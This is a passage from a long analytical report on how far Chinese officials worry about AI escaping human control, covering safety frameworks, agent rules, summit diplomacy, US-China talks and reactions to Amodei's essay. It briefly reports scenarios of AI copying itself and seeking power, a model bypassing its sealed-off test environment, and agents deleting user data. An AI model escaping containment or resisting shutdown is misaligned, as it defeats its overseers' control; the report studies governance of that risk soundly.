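Binding rules are usually better evidence of official concern than speeches, because companies have to spend money to comply and officials have to enforce them. Since 2024, Chinese officials have described loss of control in several policy documents, in increasingly specific terms. But no Chinese rule now in force seems to require companies to test whether their models would escape human control, and outsiders know of no company that has been penalized for neglecting that danger.

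| Measure | Issued by | Does it bind companies? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | A standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration | No | Describes loss of control and, since 2025, makes preventing it a principle |
| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | The Central Committee and the State Council | Not directly, since it instructs officials | "Artificial intelligence security" incidents in general |
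| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Probably not on their own | "Operational loss of control", among other risks |
| Mandatory standard on agent security (approved as a project in July 2026) | The national standards agency | Yes, once finished | Not yet known |
| National AI law | Nobody yet | Not yet | Not yet known |

### Three frameworks in three years

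The most detailed official descriptions of loss of control are in the three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published the first edition in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises the scenario, in which a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The committee wrote only that this could not be ruled out.

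The September 2025 edition added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. The committee also adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle. An expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website explained that the principle guards against risks to human survival.

If AI improves gradually, regulators can wait until weak systems misbehave in small ways and write the rules then. But if it may improve in a sudden leap, tests and ways to shut systems down have to exist beforehand. Anyone who believed the 2025 wording would therefore have good reason to want binding rules early.

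The third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's online announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration guided the work and its data centre helped draft it. The framework is therefore closer to government policy than the committee's name suggests.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself and so speeding up its own development. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this development will outrun human foresight and control "requires attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). This is a change from 2024, when the committee wrote about what a future AI might do.

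A call for vigilance is much weaker than an obligation. On the next page, the drafters call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), as they did in 2024, and list preventing loss of control last among their five principles. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) classifies the first two editions as non-binding guidance, and there is no sign that the third has more legal force.

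Some of the new wording comes from Xi. The drafters say they are trying to answer the "four questions of the times", evidently the four he asked in Shanghai two months earlier. Their guiding principle, to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is safe and controllable, repeats the title of his second point. These phrases show that the bureaucracy was paying attention to his speech, but because they are borrowed from it, they are not separate evidence of official concern.

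The part on AI agents may have more practical effect. An appendix on managing their risks takes up about nine of the 48 pages of Chinese text. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who thought the April 2025 study session had only amplified existing priorities, finds the new framework more significant. He says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that there is "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

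Officials admit that their testing has gaps. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the launch, quotes Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data centre as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. If regulators do not yet test guardrails routinely, they probably don't routinely test whether a model will try to copy itself to another machine.

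A second official in the same report said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. That could become a serious system, but its usefulness against loss of control would depend on what the assessors had to look for.

### Earthquakes, epidemics and AI

The National Emergency Response Plan has much more authority than the frameworks because it comes from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Its February 2025 revision added AI security to a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", which also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse.

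This interpretation infers a lot from a list. The list also includes network data security, and data breaches rarely kill anyone, so the drafters may not have been thinking of mass death when they added AI. The AI entry uses the word *anquan* without saying what would count as an incident.

A guide to generative AI emergencies, which TC260 finished in September 2025, gives some idea of what officials expect. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers cyberattacks that use AI, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, and recommends automated monitoring of user inputs and model outputs. Such monitoring would help with many problems, including some forms of misuse, but would help less with an agent that had already copied itself to machines its developer didn't control.

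Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules so far mostly target content and ordinary security problems, and that preparations for catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model turns out to have particular dangerous abilities. Because they are arguing for a new requirement, they have some incentive to present existing policy as already heading that way, which makes their account of what is missing more convincing.

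### Rules for agents

Official concern has come closest to producing practical requirements for AI agents. In March 2026, hundreds of people queued outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent to have an agent called OpenClaw installed on their computers. *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) recounts that some users then lost sensitive data, and that regulators banned the software in banks and other sensitive sectors. Within weeks, the government told a group of experts to propose safety standards and rules for how agents behave.

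In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and security holes.

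After OpenClaw, "operational loss of control" may mean little more than an agent deleting the wrong files. The remedy is useful either way, because a company that can detect and stop an agent that is emptying someone's inbox has at least part of what it would need to stop one that is evading its operators. However, such guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own.

In July the national standards agency approved work on a mandatory standard called "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications", according to a weekly industry bulletin. Companies would have to obey it, unlike a recommended standard, which is voluntary. If the drafters include a test of whether an agent resists being shut down, this would be the first binding Chinese rule aimed directly at loss of control, but if they cover only passwords, permissions and personal data, it would be a cybersecurity rule applied to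 agents.

### The law that keeps slipping

A national AI law could settle many of these questions. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, said it would speed up work on the law.

Officials have since described the law's progress in different ways. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, which sounds like a much earlier stage. In September Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called for faster progress on specific laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. He would have little need to ask for this if a finished draft were about to appear.

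The NDRC's involvement is a clue to what the law might look like. Its spokesman promised a "dynamic balance" between development and *anquan*. He also praised DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, for releasing open-source models with around a trillion parameters or more, and said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. A law from this agency could still include strict rules for the most dangerous systems, but they probably wouldn't be its main purpose.

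### An association and some promises

The China AI Safety and Development Association, sometimes described as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It does not seem to have published a budget or a staff count, whereas the British institute's predecessor started in 2023 with £100 million of public money. The association also has no known power to inspect a model or delay its release.

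The association can bring companies together. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. At a meeting the association convened in July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, which also covers the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". That wording fits misuse, such as a user building a pathogen, better than it fits loss of control, such as a model escaping its developer.

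The same month, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI addressed loss of control much more directly in a serious but voluntary framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines", where a company should add safeguards, and "red lines", where it may have to stop development or withhold a model.

Chinese developers disclose little about such risks. Zhang and colleagues name only one company that has tested for them, DeepSeek, which reportedly checked whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good or whether a bad result would have changed its plans. The government also does not seem to publish how much it spends on AI safety research, though that would be one of the simplest measures of how much it cares.

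In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed the sealed-off environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. A regulator worried about loss of control would have had an obvious reason to question the company. The Straits Times report on the incident mentions no action by Chinese regulators, though they may have acted privately.

California law requires more than China's rules do. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so China's lack of a binding rule doesn't by itself set its leaders apart from America's.

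### What companies do get punished for

Beijing can be strict with technology companies when it wants to be. Any company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, the company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values". A recommended standard from April 2025, which helps companies prepare for the assessment, lists 31 risks. These are grouped under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, and loss of control does not clearly fit under any of them.

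Regulators enforce the rules on content. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. The agency can also impose severe penalties for data violations. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, then worth $1.2 billion, for breaking data and cybersecurity rules.

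Cybersecurity also has a proper legal basis. *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (Li, 2026) reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, covers AI for the first time. Officials could one day use its provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks against models that evade control. The ban on OpenClaw in banks shows how quickly officials act when they fear hackers and leaks. It was also one of the few times the authorities seemed willing to slow the spread of an AI product, even though large Chinese companies hoped to make money from it.

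Companion chatbots got binding rules in July 2026, including a ban on encouraging emotional dependence. That same week, the industry bulletin reported a voluntary pact on how AI agents handle personal data.

Jobs are an intermediate case. In 2025 the State Council called for assessments of how AI applications affect employment, and a national standard offering guidance on them followed within months, but the assessments are not mandatory. The firmest measure so far is a labour arbitration ruling, publicised by the Beijing authorities in December 2025, that a company may not dismiss someone simply because AI can now do the job. The employer had to pay, but under an existing labour law rather than a new AI rule. Sheehan suspects the authorities see such rulings mainly as a way to slow layoffs and gain time.

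He has also asked groups of about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks, including catastrophic risk. The risk to jobs came sixth in early 2024, but two years later it was virtually tied with misinformation for first place, far ahead of everything else. He acknowledges that these surveys are tiny and unscientific, but the participants inform government regulation, and their ranking largely matches the order in which regulators have acted.

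Xinhua unintentionally gave similar evidence in a July 2026 commentary on Xi's promise to keep AI under human control. Its reporters listed what China had done so far: the revised Cybersecurity Law, rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and ethics standards. A binding rule about AI systems that escape their operators would have been an ideal example, so they presumably left it out because there wasn't one.

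### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026, in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration, is the most detailed recent statement on AI from a senior security official. Chen begins with eight points drawn from Xi's statements, and the first is AI's importance as a strategic technology, according to the English version in Cowhig (2026), *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. He then sets out six risks, listed below in the order of the Chinese text.

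| | What AI affects | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" that spread rumours with deepfakes and automated accounts |
| 2 | Cybersecurity | Countries and groups that use AI to find and exploit security holes |
| 3 | Secrets | Foreign spies, careless users of foreign AI products, and weaknesses in agents such as OpenClaw |
| 4 | Access to technology | Countries that restrict exports and keep their AI systems closed |
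| 5 | Social governance | Opaque or biased algorithms, misused data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible |
| 6 | War | Armed forces that use AI for intelligence, decisions and targeting |

Loss of control is not among the six dangers on the list. Human adversaries cause most of them. The main exception is the fifth, where Chen worries about bias, privacy and laws that can't keep up. His remark on OpenClaw comes closest to describing a runaway agent, but his concern is that someone could take over the user's device remotely, which would be misuse.

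The order is weaker evidence of Chen's priorities than it looks. Political security comes first in official Chinese thinking about national security generally, so he would probably have put it first whatever he thought about AI. War comes last, but he can't have thought it was the least important of the six. In April he had written in *Qiushi* that military AI was emerging as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

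The list also resembles his ministry's duties. The ministry catches spies and protects the Party's rule, so its minister would naturally write about spies and threats to the Party.

Less than two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity bureau, had given a different list at a press briefing. The second of its five AI risks was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning traditional security methods and that 极端失控风险 ("extreme loss-of-control risk") was emerging, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chen and Wang both included foreign technological dominance and the misuse of AI, but only Wang included loss of control.

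Chen's omission is therefore weak evidence that Beijing dismisses the danger, and more strongly suggests that senior officials did not yet all have to mention loss of control. Xi had used the term in public two months earlier, and Chen built the opening of his essay around Xi's words. If the leadership had wanted its security agencies to treat runaway AI as a leading threat to the country, the minister would probably have included it in his list of such threats.

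His proposed remedies are broader than his list. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) mentions stronger security reviews, more research into where AI is heading, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. Officials could use all of these against loss of control if they chose to.

### Why name a danger and not regulate it?

Several explanations could account for official documents that warn of losing control of AI while almost nothing forces companies to prevent it.

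Bureaucratic competition may help explain why the Cyberspace Administration talks about loss of control and the Ministry of State Security doesn't. Sheehan has heard that in 2023 China's leaders gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy because they did not want to leave it mainly to the Cyberspace Administration, which focuses on controlling content. He warns readers to treat this account with great caution. If it is true, the Cyberspace Administration had a reason to look for new dangers that it was well placed to handle, and TC260 published the first framework about a year later. But Sheehan also reports that the Cyberspace Administration became much more accommodating towards companies in this period. An agency using a new danger to gain power over companies would not do that.

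Foreign influence clearly explains some of the wording. The 2024 scenario, in which an AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, closely follows arguments that Western researchers had made for years. The frameworks are also meant partly for foreign readers. The third edition includes a complete English version, and officials present the frameworks as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The concern may still be sincere, since people can borrow an argument because they find it convincing. A wish to impress foreigners also doesn't explain the emergency plan or the guidelines on agents, which are mainly instructions for Chinese officials and companies.

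China's habit of starting with soft rules explains more of the lack of binding ones. Regulators often begin with a general statement and make it more precise over several years. The requirement to label AI-generated content first appeared in 2021, when hardly anyone enforced it, and regulators did not finish the details until autumn 2025. If rules on loss of control followed the same timetable from September 2024, firm ones would arrive around 2028. The sequence so far fits quite well, with a framework in 2024, a principle in 2025, and guidelines and a planned mandatory standard for agents in 2026. On this view, the absence of binding rules in December 2026 is weak evidence of how worried anyone is.

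But Beijing doesn't always take four years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and binding Chinese rules on generative AI took effect the following August. Regulators restricted OpenClaw within weeks. Officials seem to reserve the slow approach for problems they consider important but not urgent.

The remaining explanation, early preparation, is the most favourable. The Straits Times concludes that the authorities regard AI escaping human oversight as "serious enough to plan for", which seems fair. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. People with that view might well write frameworks and commission standards while continuing to develop AI. A government adviser in Beijing quoted in *Why China's government worries about AI* was blunter about the limits of this preparation, saying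 that winning the AI race was a matter of "life or death".

Early preparation and the habit of using soft rules together fit the record better than bureaucratic competition or foreign influence. They suggest that Chinese regulators consider loss of control a real possibility and expect to have time to deal with it. The sudden leap in the 2025 framework is hard to reconcile with that expectation. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International, calls China's approach to regulation iterative and cautions that neither Beijing nor Washington appears ready for a real loss-of-control incident. If one happened before the rules were finished, China could probably act faster than most countries to order its companies to stop, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

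## What does China's diplomacy on AI reveal about its leaders' views?

China's diplomacy on AI is aimed mainly at foreigners, unlike its AI rules, which are directed at Chinese officials and companies. A government can have many reasons to tell foreigners that it worries about AI. It may want to join the meetings where other countries discuss AI rules, win the support of developing countries, or gain a reputation for responsibility that weakens the case for restricting its access to chips. In 2024 Sheehan described Beijing's safety concerns as growing but still "tied up in geopolitical competition".

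The motives are hard to separate because the same officials act on all of them at once. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service (2026). Three days later, Xi told Trump that AI must always stay under human control. Both statements present China as the responsible power, and Xi could have made his whether or not he was worried about AI's risks.

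Most of China's AI diplomacy since 2023 reveals little about what its leaders believe, because a government unworried about catastrophic AI risk would have done much the same in its position. China's hostile response to Dario Amodei in September 2026 also reveals little, for the same reason, though many people took it as a rejection of AI safety.

### Signing and not signing

In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the summit's declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and listed problems of control as one possible cause.

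China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and signed the Bletchley Declaration there. Someone more senior presumably approved the signature, but may not have thought hard about the text, which committed China to nothing specific. A government unworried about catastrophic AI risk would very likely have signed too. Some British politicians had opposed inviting China, and a refusal would have helped them argue for excluding it next time. The summit also let Wu promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier.

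China's later choices make the signature look even less informative. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers issued a statement that described the danger more precisely, including models that might evade human oversight or copy themselves. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed it, but China did not. In February 2025 China did sign a statement in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which contained little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

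Whether China signed AI summit statements probably depended more on who was hosting, who had drafted the text and who else was going to sign than on how worried its leaders were. China signed in November 2023, did not sign in Seoul six months later, and signed in Paris in February 2025. Its leaders' concern does not seem to have lapsed around the time of Seoul, because in July 2024 the Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. Beijing is also unlikely to have avoided the Seoul statement because it mentioned loss of control, since a Chinese standards committee described the same danger that September.

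The same caution applies to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China did not sign, but neither did the United States, more than 180 other countries, Google or Meta. Six weeks earlier China had agreed to set up a channel with the United States for communicating about AI incidents, so it evidently did not object in principle to sharing alerts.

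### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than Bletchley in one respect, because Xi made the commitment himself and both governments published it.

Still, Xi could easily have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons without being worried about catastrophic AI risk. A leader who commands nuclear weapons generally wants to be the one who decides whether to fire them, and the Party insists on absolute command of the army. Ordinary software faults and false alarms are also good reasons to keep a human in charge, even for someone who doesn't believe that an AI system might develop goals of its own.

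China may have given something up by making the commitment. The US Defense Department reports that China is working on the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That would leave only minutes for a decision and make it tempting to hand more of the work to software. But outsiders can't inspect China's command system, so they can't tell whether the commitment has changed anything.

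In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI that included human control over nuclear decisions. China declined to join them, but two months later Xi gave Biden much the same assurance. His view of nuclear weapons and computers probably hadn't changed in that time, which suggests that diplomacy mattered more than any change of mind. He may have preferred to give the assurance directly to an American president.

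### An organization for Shanghai

In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published a plan to export American AI to allied countries. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with the Global South. Xi promoted the organization to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn.

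Even a government with no fear of AI would have had good reasons to propose the organization. It could bring China influence over technical rules, goodwill from poorer countries and customers for Chinese models. Beijing also knew that the approach could win support, because in July 2024 the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors.

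A worried government might also want such an organization, but presumably one that would address the danger, for example by testing models or investigating accidents. Li talked mainly about access to the technology. His proposal is therefore good evidence that the leadership wants to shape how the world governs AI, but we can't infer much from it about what the leadership fears.

### What Xi and Trump agreed on AI

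Xi and Trump met in Busan in October 2025, in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington that September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last two meetings produced the clearest commitments on AI, which the two governments describe differently.

| Reported outcome | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| A channel for communicating about AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
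| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September) | Not mentioned | Agreed |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Not mentioned | Agreed, according to Scott Bessent |
| Joint safety rules for AI (November) | Not mentioned | Agreed, according to Trump |

Only the first two are firm. Xinhua included both in its list of eight outcomes from Washington, and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes them in almost the same words. The Chinese and American documents don't agree this closely on every point. Lianhe Zaobao (2026), a Singaporean newspaper, found that only five of the eight Chinese points fully matched the American document.

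The military pledge would matter most, if Xi really made it. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, announced it in a television interview after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, but the third would allow it if a general had ordered the operation.

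Xinhua's summary of the same meeting mentions no such pledge. Chinese summaries leave a lot out, so Xi may have agreed to something. But outsiders should be cautious about crediting him with a promise that only the other side has reported, especially since he had told the Politburo in July to expand the military use of intelligent technology. The claim about joint safety rules rests on a remark Trump made to reporters at the White House. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported the remark but gave no detail about what the rules would say.

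Xi's reported words are more modest. In Washington, according to Xinhua, he said the two countries should "jointly" prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Misuse was the only specific danger he named. In Shenzhen he mentioned AI in one sentence, after cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. He asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's *anquan* risks, and repeated the phrase about human control. The drafters had Trump talk about "super intelligence" and Xi about "AI", so they were paying attention to the wording.

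How the incident channel came about is more informative than anything Xi said about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the US proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls. China accepted within the week. By contrast, Chinese diplomats had come to Geneva in 2024 to talk about AI risk mainly to get export controls lifted.

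On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and three days later Xi still called for coordination on AI risk. He could have refused to talk in protest, as China did in July 2024 when it suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. His call is probably the best diplomatic evidence that Beijing wants to talk about AI risk for some reason other than chips.

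That reason need not be loss of control. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI talks as part of trade consultations. China was getting lower tariffs on about $30 billion of its exports, and may not have wanted to risk the deal by refusing a communication line that required almost nothing of it. Cyberattacks alone would justify such a line. If an AI agent built by criminals in one country attacked a power grid in the other, both governments would want a quick way to establish that it was not an act of war.

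The channel's purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that neither side has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The Kimi K3 model's escape from its test environment in Britain that August may or may not count. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also hoped to exchange views on how to test large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), but Xinhua's summary of the meeting does not mention testing.

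Using the channel would reveal far more about the leaders' views than agreeing to it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two militaries had lines for such emergencies. If Beijing used the AI channel to report that a Chinese model had evaded its developer, it would be admitting an embarrassing failure to its main rival, which a government unworried about AI risk would have little reason to do.

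### The reply to Amodei

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and for the United States to deny China powerful chips and the machines for making them. He also called for action against smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and distillation, which is training a model on the output of a rival's model. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". He argued that the United States should keep its lead and try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

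China's leaders could reject this offer whether or not they feared AI, because it called for China to accept restraint and for Washington to make sure that China stayed behind. Suppose, using invented figures, that worried leaders would have a 90% chance of rejecting such an offer and unworried leaders a 98% chance. An analyst who initially saw a 50% chance that the leaders were worried should lower it only to 48% after a rejection.

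Some of the replies carried much more authority than others. The most authoritative came from the foreign ministry, whose spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. Spokespeople state approved positions, so this was the government's view, though Xi had not necessarily considered it.

What Guo meant depends on the question he was answering, which the *Global Times* has described in two ways. Qi presented his words as a response to the "slow down" narrative. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published a day later, the reporter had asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. The second account better fits the rest of Guo's sentence, since confrontation and competition occur between countries. He was probably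 complaining about fear of China, and he said little about whether people should fear AI.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. This quotation is second-hand, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, takes it from the *Global Times*. One would also expect this response from a ministry responsible for trade, since Amodei had asked for tighter trade restrictions.

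The phrase "Cold War script" in Stan's headline came from the *Global Times*, which has much less authority than either ministry. The newspaper mostly quoted researchers and industry commentators, who mostly attacked Amodei's motives. One, Zhang Xiaorong, argued that leading companies wanted to turn a temporary advantage into permanent rules. Another, Liu Dian, thought that expensive safety tests and audits would hurt small companies more than large ones.

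Some people outside China share these suspicions. David Sacks, a former White House official for AI, accused the American companies of trying to capture their regulators, and Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Even if the suspicions are justified, the danger could still be real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

Of the commentators, Li Yong, a trade researcher, came closest to rejecting the danger. He told Qi that talk of runaway AI was a "packaged narrative" to protect investors. But the *Global Times* also conceded that "legitimate safety concerns around AI require global discussion". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, made a stronger objection. He said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation but also wanted to hold China back. A Chinese official terrified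 of losing control of AI could have made the same objection.

No member of the Standing Committee seems to have publicly answered Amodei's essay. Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks appeared the same weekend, but he is not in the Politburo and did not discuss a slowdown. When Xi spoke in Washington twelve days after Amodei's essay, he did not dismiss the danger. He said the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other, which sounds like a complaint about chip controls.

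Xi also made no public counteroffer. A very worried leadership might have offered to slow down if the Americans did too and dropped their chip controls. That offer would have tested American sincerity well, and it would have embarrassed Washington if Trump had refused. Its absence is some evidence that China's leaders are not very worried, but the evidence is weak because Xi was about to make a state visit and could have raised the idea privately.

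In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang found that people outside government expressed more scepticism about a slowdown than opposition to it. This matters because someone who doubts that American companies will slow down might change their mind if the companies did so and let others check, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would not.

Their article relies on conversations with people who were willing to talk to researchers from an American institution, so it has the usual limits of such evidence.

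### What experts learn in unofficial talks

Chinese and Western experts also meet without officially representing their governments, in what diplomats call Track 2 dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety publish their conclusions, but many other meetings are private. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023.

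Participants in these meetings can ask what a Chinese phrase means, which ministry wanted it, and whether anybody objected. They may also learn which arguments Chinese officials find convincing. Official texts can't provide this information, which is often more useful for working out why a policy looks as it does than another close reading of a Xinhua summary.

Unofficial talks can also carry ideas to leaders. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Five years later Moscow signed a treaty that strictly limited them. American scientists had been making the argument to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings for years, and Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives these contacts part of the credit. But the Soviet leaders may also have feared losing a race to build such defences, so even in this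 famous success it is hard to tell how much influence the scientists had.

There is less evidence that anything similar has happened with AI. One suggested example, Xi's phrase "international public good", is a weak one.

Participants can also mislead each other, sometimes without knowing it. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet health officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 some of them came to the United States to present their evidence. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had talked with them, found the explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and showed that the anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory. Some of the Soviet doctors who defended the official story may have believed it, since the army had not told them what it was doing at the laboratory.

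Similarly, a Chinese professor today could honestly report, based on one encouraging conversation with a vice-minister, that the leadership is worried. Professors also have reasons to exaggerate their access, because foreigners are more likely to invite someone the Politburo seems to listen to. They usually need permission to travel and may expect to report on the meeting when they return, so they have to be careful about what they say. Many Western participants attend because they hope for an agreement, and they may pay more attention to signs that one is possible.

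Selection may be an even bigger problem. Suppose China has 100 influential experts on AI policy, and 20 of them are seriously worried about losing control of AI. If half of the worried experts accept invitations to safety dialogues, but only one in eight of the others do, ten of each will attend. Even if everyone spoke honestly, a Western participant would find that half of the Chinese experts in the room were worried, although the true figure was one in five.

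It helps to ask participants for claims that somebody can check later. If a Chinese expert says the leadership is alarmed, a visitor could ask whether any ministry has funded tests of whether models resist shutdown, and when it expects the results. If tests or rules follow on roughly that timetable, the expert probably has good information, and their next claim about the leadership deserves more weight.

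## How far should the combined evidence move a careful reader?

No single speech, adviser, rule or meeting settles what China's leaders think about losing control of AI. Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they don't just repeat one another and all fit the same explanation better than its rivals. A reader has to state the rival explanations before checking the fit.

### Four readings

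1. The leaders are worried and rank the danger high. They would give up a good deal of growth or military advantage to reduce it.
2. They are worried, but they put economic development and the Party's hold on power first.
3. Their talk of danger is mainly instrumental. It gets China into negotiations, wins support from other countries and makes American chip controls look unreasonable.
4. They have no settled view, because they disagree, keep changing their minds or have never discussed the matter at length.

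The readings overlap. The line between the first and the second depends on how much the leaders would give up to reduce the risk, and a government can use a real worry for diplomatic ends.

### What a repeated phrase is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A reader multiplies their starting odds by this ratio to get their odds after seeing the evidence, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

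Every figure in this example is invented. The example compares "real concern at the top" with "none" and leaves out the fourth reading for simplicity. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 2, a 33% chance of real concern, as if 100 of 300 governments were concerned and 200 were not.

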